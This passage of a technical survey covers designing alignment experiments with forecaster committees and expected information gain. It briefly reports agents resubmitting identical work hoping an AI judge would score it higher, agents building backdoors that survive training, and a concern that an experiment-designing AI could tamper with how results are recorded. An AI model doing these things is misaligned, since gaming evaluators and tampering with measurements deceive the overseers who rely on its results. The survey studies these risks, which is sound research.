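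The scores of the untrained models probably understate their ability. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order. A model that answered at random each time would score only about 25%.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, obtained a similar result with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, and a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1%, against 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Their main test set covers the same years as the training set, so the task was easier than predicting later research.

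Wen, Si and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, one of which was alignment. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Together they judged 45 pairs, and the majority of five was right on 22, or 48.9%. The fine-tuned system was right on 29, or 64.4%. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, gives 27. The system's lead over the majority is seven pairs, so its size is quite uncertain, but the experts as a group showed no sign of beating chance.

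The experts' rate of agreement is weak evidence that they had a real consensus. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen, Si and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers of conference papers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and even five people voting by coin toss would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time.

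### Predicting how much a change helps

An experimenter usually has more than two candidates to compare. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how much a change to a fixed starting setup, such as a different learning-rate schedule, would improve a score. They used 2,653 records of finished experiments from nine research environments. The experiments had taken 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The environments cover training small language models from scratch, training finished models further, and making a model run faster.

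The researchers then compared the predicted order of the experiments with the actual order using rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with and without records of other experiments from the same environment, and for ridge regression, a simple statistical method, with the same records.

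| Environment | Opus 5, no records | Ridge regression, with records | Opus 5, with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics training | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Faster inference | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

On average, the records raised the language model's correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other environments also helped, but less. In five environments that all involve training a language model from scratch, 244 records from the other four raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

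The records mattered more than the choice of model. In the OLMo3-100M environment, the researchers tested 13 language models, at least one of which ranked the experiments worse than chance without records. Correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records did better than the best without them. More reasoning helped much less. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest effort setting to its highest increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

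This is encouraging for anyone who wants a competent committee, since a laboratory can keep records of its own experiments. But the more accurate predictors are, the less they can disagree. If two rankings each have a correlation of 0.9 with the actual order, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. If each has a correlation of only 0.5, their correlation with each other could be as low as −0.5. Giving every member the same full set of records will probably make the committee both more accurate and more uniform.

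It's unclear how well these findings carry over to alignment. Wang and colleagues predicted gains in performance and speed, and most of the pairs in the other two studies compare methods for ordinary tasks. The closest evidence comes from the *Alignment Forecasting* benchmark described earlier, where a forecaster that used past failure rates also did better than models that were only asked for a probability.

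These studies also scored a single answer, either the better idea or the expected gain, but the disagreement score needs probabilities. A predictor that ranks experiments well can still be badly calibrated, so an experimenter would have to check calibration separately.

The Amazon-led world-model study used its predictions to pick the experiments with the highest expected gain, rather than those on which predictors disagree. A later section compares the two aims.

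### Judging whether an experiment is worth running

Predicting an outcome is different from judging a proposal's worth. Two researchers might both expect that a training run won't cause misalignment, while only one of them thinks confirming this would be useful. Their forecasts agree, so the disagreement score would be zero. Researchers can also agree that an experiment is important because they expect different results. Running the experiment shows whose forecast was better, and we can then use Bayes' rule to update the weights, but the result usually won't show who was right about the experiment's importance.

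TASTE, described earlier, tests how well models judge the worth of proposed experiments. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them. No one ran the experiments for the benchmark, so a model's answer counts as correct if it matches a researcher's clear preference.

The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to Fable 5's 60%, well below the experts' estimated 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and only Fable 5 did better than chance, narrowly. The expert figure is also uncertain, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

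Some of the models' errors look like biases that better prompting or training could reduce. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, where this bias matters less.

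A model that scores low on TASTE may still choose experiments well when it has a measurable goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and a fixed computing budget. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, at least two on each, and the best expert attempt was used as the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the standard with less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

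The problems in TasteVal are designed to give quick, clear feedback, which many alignment questions don't provide. Even so, the results suggest that an experimenter should judge a model for a committee of forecasters by whether it predicts the results of past experiments, and shouldn't exclude it for disagreeing with experts about which proposals are good.

### How varied are groups of AI researchers?

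Several teams have had groups of AI agents work on alignment problems and recorded what the agents tried. These studies measure variety in the methods the agents propose rather than in their forecasts. But agents that think of the same few explanations will probably also expect similar results.

The weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training and data filtering. Agents that chose their own directions soon concentrated on a few families. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept the ideas varied, and the agents reached higher scores in less time. Each condition had one team of nine, so chance could account for some of the difference.

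*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, ran teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to train away one of ten alignment failures, and together they proposed 1,601 methods. The teams often found effective methods, but for most failures a single kind of training dominated. For example, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking trained it on pairs of better and worse responses.

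The same researchers tested whether different starting points would help. On jailbreaks, seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received five ideas, one for each agent. The researchers measured variety as the entropy of the method families among recent proposals, which could be at most 3 bits. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and those with a shared idea at 1.5, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 92% of the methods belonging to one family and 8% to another. Starting with five ideas didn't improve the final score either.

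It isn't clear why different directions lasted in one study and not in the other. The instructions may explain part of it, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner told the agents they could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try. Agents in both studies could also read each other's findings and were trying to raise the same score, so some of the convergence may just be sensible copying.

Separate groups of Claude agents can arrive at similar ideas without copying each other. Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a task in which four to six Claude agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, so that it would survive further training. The agents found the official test too easy and designed harder ones. Arcadia Impact's alignment research team had not expected this, so it repeated the task from scratch with one agent fewer. The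 new agents also concluded that the test was too easy, built stronger attacks and tried equivalent strategies.

In another task, agents had to gather evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. The original run used Fable 5 and the repeat used Opus 4.8. Without anyone suggesting it, both groups looked into the same open-source testing software, noticed that part of it had a Claude model written into the code, and calculated the share of the software's updates that Claude had written. Both groups also resubmitted identical work, hoping the AI judge would happen to score it higher. Two repeats are little evidence, but they suggest that independent copies can share unusual ideas and bad habits, and that switching to another model from the same developer may not change much.

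Shared reading probably contributes as well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute the convergence in their study to the dominant literature on each failure. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both trained a model to give the same answer when a user pushes for a different one as it gives without pressure. Reading widely isn't enough to prevent this convergence. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers later published. It found that the proposals could cite as diversely as a research community but rarely arrived at the community's concrete approaches.

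Variety can be enforced, however. In two further runs, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents train a method only if an AI judge rated it surprising enough. The winning methods were much more novel than before and scored at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. In a separate test of how the models behaved in conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

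### A committee of copies

Ten copies of one model, given the same question and prompt, are not ten separate predictors. Their answers will differ somewhat, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the model answers 0.9 half of the time and 0.1 the other half. A committee of ten copies would often appear to disagree strongly, and the formula would score the experiment at around half a bit. But this disagreement comes from chance rather than from lasting differences between the copies, so a copy that happened to answer correctly would be no better than the others at predicting the next experiment.

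The experimenter should instead average the ten answers and enter them as one forecast, here about 0.5. Repeated sampling still helps by reducing random variation and the effects of wording or order. A wide spread shows that the model can't answer the question reliably. A narrow spread is less informative because copies can repeat the same mistake with confidence, as the repeated runs at Arcadia Impact suggest.

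For copies to count as separate predictors, each needs something that stays the same from one experiment to the next, so that its successes and failures say something about its future forecasts. There are at least three candidates:

- *Evidence.* Each copy always works from its own set of papers or past results. The world-model study suggests that this can change forecasts more than switching models does. The cost is that each copy sees less. In the code environment, where only 34 records were available, the correlation rose by just 0.14. Overlapping sets might be a reasonable compromise.
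- *Training.* The experimenter fine-tunes each copy on a different selection of past results. This is the language-model version of training networks on different subsets of data, and fine-tuning produced the most accurate predictors in both studies of paired ideas.
- *Hypothesis.* Each copy forecasts as though a particular explanation were true, such as *content* or *intent*. A result then changes the weight of the explanation. LLM-AutoSciLab does something similar when it draws several candidate mechanisms from one language model. Since agents in the jailbreak study drifted away from their starting ideas so quickly, it would be safer to restate the hypothesis for every forecast.

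The copies should also give their forecasts before they see anyone else's. Sharing results afterwards seems to help, though. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum where agents could read each other's findings, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect sycophancy score, compared with 23.3% with the forum. That was a single run in each condition, but it fits the broader evidence that past results make predictors better.

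These copies would still share whatever errors come from the underlying model. A different kind of predictor may not, and it doesn't have to use much compute. In the world-model study, ridge regression with records did at least as well as Opus 5 without records in every environment in the table.

A predictor's competence has to be checked on the kind of experiment being chosen. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that predicts an experiment's result from the most similar past experiments. When it had records from the same environment, its predictions in OLMo3-100M had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual results. When it had to predict results in an environment called Nanochat from other environments' records, the correlation was −0.17. One proposed change in Nanochat was a variant of Muon, a technique for updating a model during training. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere,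 so the similarity-based method predicted an improvement of 0.018 on the study's measure. But Nanochat already used Muon, and Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the change would worsen the result by 0.035. It actually worsened it by 0.036. A committee of these two predictors would have disagreed sharply about this experiment, but running it would mainly have shown that the similarity-based method was unsuitable for a committee on Nanochat experiments.

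## Generating and ranking candidate experiments

An experimenter can use a committee to score any candidate its members can forecast. For the 8,704 combinations in the *Alignment Forecasting* benchmark, a committee of four would have to make 34,816 forecasts, which may be practical. But varying each combination across five amounts of training data, five stages of training and ten forms of test would increase the list to 2,176,000 candidates. Even with the original list, an experimenter who wants to run ten experiments at once can choose from about 7 × 10³² sets of ten. Many alignment experiments don't fit on such a grid. For example, somebody had to think of a dataset of insecure code before anyone could list it as an option.

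The experimenter therefore has to generate a manageable number of promising candidates and estimate their scores.

### Nested Monte Carlo

If an experiment has only a few possible outcomes, the experimenter can apply the formula for expected information gain directly to a random sample of hypotheses. This is difficult when there are too many outcomes to sum over. For example, testing a fine-tuned model for 16 failure modes can produce 65,536 patterns of yes and no, and a measured rate of misalignment can take any value between 0 and 1.

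The traditional solution is nested Monte Carlo, which also samples the outcomes. To score one candidate, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, according to the current weights.
2. Simulate a result of the experiment under that hypothesis.
3. Calculate p, the probability that the hypothesis gave to this result.
4. Draw M more hypotheses and average the probabilities they give to the same result. This average, m, estimates the committee's mean forecast.
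5. Calculate log₂(p ÷ m).

The estimated gain is the average of log₂(p ÷ m) over N repetitions. Each repetition needs its own M hypotheses, so the number of probabilities required grows with N × M. With N at 1,000 and M at 32, each candidate requires about 32,000. If a language model has to supply each one, scoring a candidate could take more compute than running it, since answering a benchmark question takes one fine-tuning run and 4,000 responses.

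The estimate is also too high on average, because underestimating m raises the logarithm by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the earlier example, two predictors forecast 0.9 for experiment B and two forecast 0.1, so its true gain is 0.531 bits. With M at 1, nested Monte Carlo gives an average of 1.268 bits, which is more than the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no answer. The average falls to 0.899 bits with M at 2 and to 0.582 with M at 10. Raising N makes the estimate steadier but doesn't reduce this bias.

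Accuracy therefore improves slowly. According to Rainforth and colleagues, the mean squared error usually falls no faster than the total computation to the power of −2/3. At that rate, halving the typical error takes about eight times the computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Errors matter more when the list of candidate experiments is long, because the highest of thousands of noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate.

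Rainforth and colleagues describe two improvements. The first draws the M hypotheses mostly from those that could plausibly have produced the simulated result. The second removes the bias. It treats the ideal estimate, with unlimited M, as a rough estimate plus an infinite series of corrections, each using twice as many hypotheses as the last. The program calculates one randomly chosen term and weights it to make up for the terms it skipped.

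Other researchers avoid the inner sampling by learning an approximation to the probabilities or to the gain. Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm (2026), in *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design*, write that such methods often still require a lot of computation and offer limited theoretical guarantees. They instead derive upper and lower bounds on the gain from the signal-to-noise ratio. The bounds are exact when the data depend linearly on the unknown quantities and all the distributions are normal. The bounds require outcomes that vary smoothly, so they might suit measured rates but not yes-or-no results.

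### The estimator proposed for Scientist AI

For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose training two neural networks. An information gain estimator would predict an experiment's expected information gain from its description. An experiment generator would use these predictions to learn which experiments to suggest.

The estimator would learn from synthetic triples of an experiment, a theory and an outcome. An exploratory version of the generator first samples an experiment. Scientist AI then samples a relevant theory from its posterior, simulates an outcome assuming the theory is right, and calculates log₂(p ÷ m) for the triple. The estimator learns to predict this number from the experiment's description alone.

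One triple gives little information about an experiment's value. For example, with *content* at 0.6 and *intent* at 0.4, the earlier candidate of training a model on insecure code that the user has openly requested can produce four different triples.

| Sampled theory | Simulated outcome | Share of triples | Training target (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Misalignment | 0.48 | 0.621 |
| Content | No misalignment | 0.12 | −1.263 |
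| Intent | Misalignment | 0.04 | −2.379 |
| Intent | No misalignment | 0.36 | 0.907 |

The estimator must output a single value for all four. If it is trained to minimise squared error, the best value is their weighted average, 0.378 bits, which is the expected gain calculated earlier. The estimator can also generalise from one experiment to similar ones. Scoring a new candidate then takes a single pass through the network, although the estimate may be poor for a candidate unlike any in the training data.

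### Sampling experiments with a GFlowNet

The generator would be a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. *GFlowNets*, a page from the Montreal AI institute Mila, traces the method to a 2021 paper by Emmanuel Bengio. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step. For an alignment experiment, it might choose a model, then a dataset, then a failure to test for. Training adjusts the probabilities of these steps until the chance of building any given object is proportional to its reward.

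If the reward were the expected gain and the only candidates were B, at 0.531 bits, and D, at 0.104, the generator would suggest B about 84% of the time and D about 16%. A program that only maximized the reward would always suggest B. Some variety is useful because the estimator may be wrong about its top candidate.

Proportional sampling works less well when there are many mediocre candidates. With one B and a thousand experiments like D, the generator would suggest B only 0.5% of the time. Raising every reward to the fourth power would increase this to about 41%, but would somewhat reduce variety. Bengio and colleagues require only that the probability increase with the gain, which allows such adjustments.

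Researchers have already built GFlowNets for other purposes. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) lists applications in causal discovery, biological sequence design and language model fine-tuning. *Bottom-Up Design of Quantum Optical Experiments Using Discrete Generative Models* (2026) comes with working code for a GFlowNet that designs optics experiments. However, the 2025 paper only proposes combining the generator and estimator with a posterior over scientific theories.

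*Avoid What You Know* says the main practical concern with GFlowNets is whether they find diverse, high-reward options. Bengio and colleagues discuss the same problem for the part of Scientist AI that proposes theories. They compare it to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, which measures height only where one is standing. An experiment generator could likewise miss a whole class of informative experiments if it never happened to try one.

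A generator trained against an imperfect estimator may learn to suggest experiments whose gain the estimator overestimates. A sensible precaution is to recalculate the gain more carefully for a short list of experiments before running any of them.

### Dangerous experiments and tampering

Scientist AI would also act as a guardrail before humans run a suggested experiment. It would estimate the probability that the experiment violates at least one of several plausible interpretations of a safety rule, and reject the experiment if that probability exceeds a threshold. Depending on the threshold, this could exclude some of the most informative alignment experiments, because researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave in order to study it.

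Bengio and colleagues also worry that an AI designing experiments to reduce uncertainty might tamper with the sources of information gain. For example, it could propose a test that changes how a program records the results, so that they always appear to settle the question. They would exclude such interference from the scope of the experiment and treat the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world it reasons about. The AI should then not come up with plans that alter its own code.

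This answer is more convincing for chemistry than for alignment. An alignment researcher may want to experiment on Scientist AI itself or a close copy, in which case the experiment is partly about the system's own computations. The answer also depends on someone describing the excluded interference well enough. The guardrail and the people running the experiment are further checks, but both could miss a subtle flaw in a proposed measurement.

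### Changes to the design in 2026

In *The Scientist AI* (March 2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a system that doesn't seek out experiments. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages over both and has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world". The design still has a generator, but it proposes hypotheses, arguments and questions, and a separate estimator judges their probability. Fornasiere and colleagues don't say whether LawZero, the organisation building Scientist AI, has dropped the experiment generator.

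The new design depends on consequence invariance, the rule that training must not reward the estimator for the effects of its predictions on the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to the Predictor, the part of the system that gives probabilities. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so training doesn't reward attempts to manipulate future data. Later observations may be added to the dataset, but only for a later training run.

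For the Predictor, this is a stronger protection against tampering than the 2025 answer, because it doesn't depend on how somebody words a question. But it doesn't cover whatever chooses the experiments, since choosing them for their expected gain means choosing them for their effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* puts any agency the system needs into explicit scaffolding code that people can audit.

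To choose experiments within this design, an experimenter could ask the Predictor for the probability of each outcome under each theory and use ordinary code to calculate the gain. People could then inspect the ranking rule, but they would still have to examine the candidate experiments, because one with a flawed measurement can score high.

### Language models that choose questions

Language models can already write hypotheses and candidate questions. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tested a method that combines this ability with expected information gain. Their main test was the game 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing. In each round, the method goes through these steps:

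1. The language model writes a varied batch of hypotheses, such as possible animals.
2. The model checks each hypothesis against all the earlier answers. The program discards those that make an observed answer too unlikely, removes duplicates and gives the rest equal weight.
3. The model proposes several questions, if possible ones that divide the hypotheses into groups of similar size.
4. For each question, the model gives the probability of every answer under every hypothesis, and the program calculates the expected gain.
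5. The program asks the question with the highest gain and records the answer.

Choudhury and colleagues tried six language models on 100 targets in each category. On average, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points compared with simply asking the model for its next question. They also changed one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates in percent.

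| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Same, with written reasoning first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM, ignoring noise in the answers | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM, with the model picking the "most informative" question | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM, without filtering hypotheses | 25 | 52 | 19 |

Filtering made the biggest difference for animals and things. Without it, the model kept proposing hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and it became confident too soon. When training runs are noisy, an alignment experimenter would do better to reweight hypotheses than to filter them out.

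The model was also much worse than the formula at picking the best question from a list, even though the formula used the model's own probabilities. This suggests that an experimenter should ask a language model to forecast results under each hypothesis, then use the formula to rank the experiments.

Choudhury and colleagues also advise against asking the model for a single overall forecast instead of averaging its forecasts under the different hypotheses. A language model's overall forecast doesn't necessarily equal that average, and if it doesn't, the formula no longer gives an information gain. The two would have to match in a system such as Scientist AI before anyone could safely use this shortcut.

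The advantage was smaller in a second test, in which the program asked users five questions about their taste in films and then recommended ten films. A taste in films is harder to specify precisely than an animal, and hypotheses about alignment may be more like tastes than animals.

Later work has applied the same idea to science. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines a language model with Bayesian experimental design to find mechanistic models from limited data. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compared ways of choosing biology experiments. The first experiment chosen by expected information gain yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the first chosen by the best simply prompted model. The advantage was largest on the GWAS and DepMap datasets, while the leading methods were statistically tied on Tahoe. The study measured information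 as a drop in entropy, which an overconfident model can achieve without getting closer to the truth.

### Choosing a batch

Training runs can take days, so a laboratory may want to start several at once. The candidates with the highest individual scores may be near-duplicates, so they don't necessarily make the best batch. Suppose B2 repeats B with a slightly different dataset, and every predictor makes the same forecast for both. Another candidate, G, has forecasts of 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 and a gain of 0.278 bits. The table compares two batches, assuming that chance affects each run separately.

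| Batch | Sum of separate gains (bits) | Joint gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| B and B2 | 1.062 | 0.742 |
| B and G | 0.809 | 0.809 |

B and B2 both test predictors 1 and 2 against predictors 3 and 4, so the second result partly repeats the first. G tests predictors 1 and 3 against 2 and 4, so it is the better experiment to run alongside B, despite its lower score.

*BatchBALD* introduced choosing batches by their joint gain. The formula is the same as for a single experiment, but the outcome is now the whole pattern of results. Ten yes-or-no experiments have 1,024 possible patterns, and twenty have over a million, so large batches again require sampling. To avoid comparing every possible batch, the method starts with the best single experiment and repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint gain the most. Choosing ten experiments from 8,704 candidates this way requires computing about 87,000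 scores instead of 7 × 10³². The next section covers how close the resulting batch comes to the best one.

A near-duplicate is sometimes worth running, as repeating B was in the earlier example. The joint score accounts for this, but a rule against similar experiments would not. We would still need a joint score if we sampled from a GFlowNet, because we would sample B and B2 equally often.

Experiments run in parallel can't be chosen using each other's results. Rainforth and colleagues say that choosing one experiment at a time is usually more effective than fixing them all in advance. A batch makes more sense when waiting for each result would delay the work too much.

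### Gain per unit of cost

Candidates also differ in cost. A simple rule is to divide each experiment's expected gain by its cost and run the one with the highest ratio. If B costs $1,000 and D costs $150, B's expected gain is 0.053 bits per $100 and D's is 0.069, so D ranks higher.

This can be a mistake when the budget is small. An experimenter with $1,000 who runs D first can't then afford B. Six runs of D would cost $900 and provide 0.457 bits, assuming that the predictors' doubts about D reflect variation between runs, while a single run of B would provide 0.531 bits. If D cost only $100, ten runs would provide 0.603 bits, and D would be the better purchase. Comparing whole spending plans is therefore safer than comparing ratios when one experiment would use up much of the budget.

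Experiments can also overlap in the resources they need. In the *Alignment Forecasting* benchmark, a researcher who has fine-tuned a model can test it for all 16 failure modes. The first test requires the training run, but each further test needs only another set of responses. Counting the full training run against every test would make the later ones look like poor value. The experimenter should therefore calculate the resources needed for a batch as a whole, just like its gain.

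## How fast chosen experiments can narrow the field

Generating candidates and collecting forecasts is worth the work only if it saves experiments. In the best case, a tenfold gain in precision takes only three or four more experiments, whereas random choice would require about ten times as many in total. In other cases, choosing carefully saves almost no experiments.

### Finding a threshold by halving

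Suppose a model becomes misaligned once the share of insecure code in its training data passes some threshold. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the results contain no noise. To narrow the threshold to an interval one percentage point wide, an experimenter would start with a share of 50%. If the model becomes misaligned, the threshold is lower and the next run uses 25%; otherwise, the next run uses 75%. Each run halves the interval, so after seven runs it is about 0.8 points wide.

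Picking shares at random would be much less efficient, because more and more of them would fall outside the remaining interval, where earlier results already determine the answer. After n random runs, the remaining interval is on average 2 ÷ (n + 2) of the full range, so it takes 198 runs to bring the average down to one percentage point. Evenly spaced shares would take 99 runs. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls this kind of problem a canonical example of the advantage of choosing experiments.

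However, the grid's runs can all start at once, while halving takes seven rounds. If each run takes several days, it may be better to do a few runs in each round. Three evenly spaced runs cut the interval to a quarter, so four rounds are enough. Two rounds are enough with nine runs in each, since nine runs cut the interval to a tenth.

The interval is a version space, the set of hypotheses still consistent with the data. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) measures progress by how much of the prior probability remains in the version space. Each halving of that probability provides one bit of information, and a run outside the interval provides none.

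### Gaining information without gaining accuracy

Shrinking the version space quickly doesn't always lead to good predictions. Suppose two models have unrelated thresholds, and the experimenter will later have to predict the result for either model at a random share. The version space is now a rectangle, with one side for each threshold. Testing either model at the middle of its interval halves the rectangle's area and provides one bit, so information gain gives no reason to switch between models.

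But the error depends on the lengths of the sides. If the experimenter predicts using thresholds picked at random from the version space, a third of the predictions are wrong at the start. Ten runs on one model provide ten bits but reduce the error only to 17%, because the other model is still untested. Five runs on each model also provide ten bits, and they reduce the error to 1%.

Freund and colleagues conclude that expected gain is not enough on its own to choose experiments, because it ignores how often each situation will come up. Query by committee avoids this problem by drawing candidates at random from the situations that matter and running only those on which the predictors disagree. The candidate list for alignment experiments should therefore resemble the conditions in which people will use the results.

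### The query-by-committee theorem

The version that Freund and colleagues analyse has a committee of two and works as follows:

1. Draw a candidate at random.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the version space, in proportion to their probability.
3. If they predict the same result, skip the candidate. If they differ, run the experiment and remove every hypothesis that the result contradicts.
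4. Stop after a long enough series of skipped candidates, and predict with a hypothesis drawn from what remains.

The two hypotheses differ half of the time on a candidate that splits the version space evenly, but only 2% of the time on one that splits it 99 to 1. The procedure therefore favours even splits without searching for the best one.

The theorem has two conditions. One is that the hypotheses have a finite VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that they can sort into yes and no in every possible way. For a single threshold, d is 1. The other is that the expected gain of the next experiment stays above some fixed floor of g bits, whatever the earlier results were. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure stops with an error rate below ε after fewer than

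(10 × (d + 1) ÷ g) × ln(4m ÷ δ)

experiments. Here m is a limit on the number of candidates it examines, and it grows only slightly faster than 1 ÷ ε. Since m appears inside a logarithm, the error falls exponentially as the number of experiments grows.

The proof compares two rates of information growth. If someone ran every candidate experiment, the total information would grow only logarithmically, because results become easier to predict as they accumulate. The chosen experiments each provide at least g bits on average, so their total grows at least in proportion to their number. But they are a subset of the candidates and can't provide more information than the whole set, so the gaps between them must keep growing.

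A long gap means that two random hypotheses from the version space rarely disagree. The true hypothesis is itself a random draw from the prior, so it is as likely to disagree with a random hypothesis as another random hypothesis would be. The rate of disagreement within the committee therefore equals the rate of error.

This last step assumes, as before, that one of the hypotheses is exactly right and that the results contain no noise. The prior must also accurately describe how likely each hypothesis is, and the committee members must be independent draws from the posterior, which a handful of language models are not.

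The floor on information gain is a further assumption, and it depends on the available experiments. For a single threshold, the average gain is always 0.84 bits. Freund and colleagues also prove a floor of 0.672 bits for a family of geometric problems with any number of dimensions. In these problems, the gain from random examples shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added. *Structural query-by-committee* (2018) still assumes such a floor.

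The theorem describes the rate of progress but is a poor guide to the actual number of experiments. For one threshold, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives an upper limit of about 490 experiments. Halving needs only seven, and random choice also needs fewer than 490 on average. But reducing the error to 0.1% raises the limit only to about 550, while random choice would need ten times as many experiments as before.

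### The counting bound

A simpler argument gives a minimum number of experiments, which is useful for small budgets. Singling out one of 64 equally likely theories takes 6 bits, because 64 is 2⁶. A yes-or-no experiment provides at most one bit, so any method needs at least six experiments on average. If each experiment provides only 0.531 bits, like B in the earlier example, the average is at least 11.3.

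| Gain per experiment (bits) | Average number needed for 64 theories, at least | Greatest narrowing after ten experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 6 | 1,024-fold |
| 0.531 (like B) | 11.3 | 40-fold |
| 0.104 (like D) | 58 | 2-fold |

These figures assume that every experiment has the same gain as the first. Repeating B wouldn't maintain that gain, since it fell to 0.211 bits on the second run. The experimenter needs different experiments that each divide the remaining theories roughly evenly.

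A test that splits the possibilities exactly in half would also gain 0.531 bits if one answer in ten were wrong. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) reports that such searches can reach the counting bound as the number of possibilities becomes very large. Being nearly sure of the answer takes extra tests. A formula in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), which is also exact only for very large searches, gives about 14 tests for 64 possibilities and 95% confidence.

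Because results are noisy, an experimenter who ran six halving tests and discarded every theory that a result contradicted would get six correct answers only 53% of the time, and would otherwise discard the true theory. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses a simple remedy, which is to repeat each test and take the majority answer. Running each test five times raises the chance that all six answers are correct to about 95%, but takes 30 runs. Reweighting the theories by Bayes' rule can take fewer, because the experimenter then repeats tests only where doubt remains.

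Measuring more in each experiment also raises the limit on how much information it can provide. Testing a fine-tuned model for 16 failure modes could in principle provide 16 bits from one training run. The actual gain will be much lower if the failures tend to occur together or if the theories make the same predictions about most of them.

### Problems that resist halving

The counting bound is a minimum, and some problems require far more experiments. Suppose a model has a backdoor with one of 100 equally likely triggers, and each experiment tests one trigger. Identifying the trigger takes 6.6 bits, so the bound is seven experiments. But the first experiment has a 99% chance of a negative result, which would rule out only one trigger, so its expected information gain is 0.08 bits. Finding the trigger takes about 50 experiments on average, and no order of testing is better than any other.

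Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) shows that such cases arise even among very simple hypotheses. Suppose a failure appears only when the share of some data falls within a certain band. If the band may be only one percentage point wide, the experimenter has to search for it almost point by point. But if it covers 40% of the range, random tests hit it after 2.5 attempts on average, and halving then finds both edges quickly. The number of experiments needed can therefore depend heavily on which hypothesis is true, and the experimenter doesn't know that in advance.

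Different experiments can sometimes restore halving. In one of Dasgupta's examples, adding a few unusual cases to the pool makes a slow problem fast, because those cases divide the difficult hypotheses evenly. For the backdoor, testing 50 of the triggers in a single input would do the same, if the triggers don't interfere with each other. Seven such tests would be enough. If every candidate experiment has a low score, inventing a new type of experiment may be more productive than ranking the existing ones more carefully.

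*The true sample complexity of active learning* proves that choosing experiments does help in many of these supposedly hopeless cases, often exponentially, but only in the limit of many experiments. The advantage may begin only after the experimenter has found the narrow band, and a laboratory that can run only ten experiments may never reach that point.

### Limits set by noise

In the search among 64 theories, the minimum number of tests only about doubled when one test in ten gave a wrong answer, because each result still clearly favoured one side. Noise does much more damage when it is concentrated on the questions in dispute.

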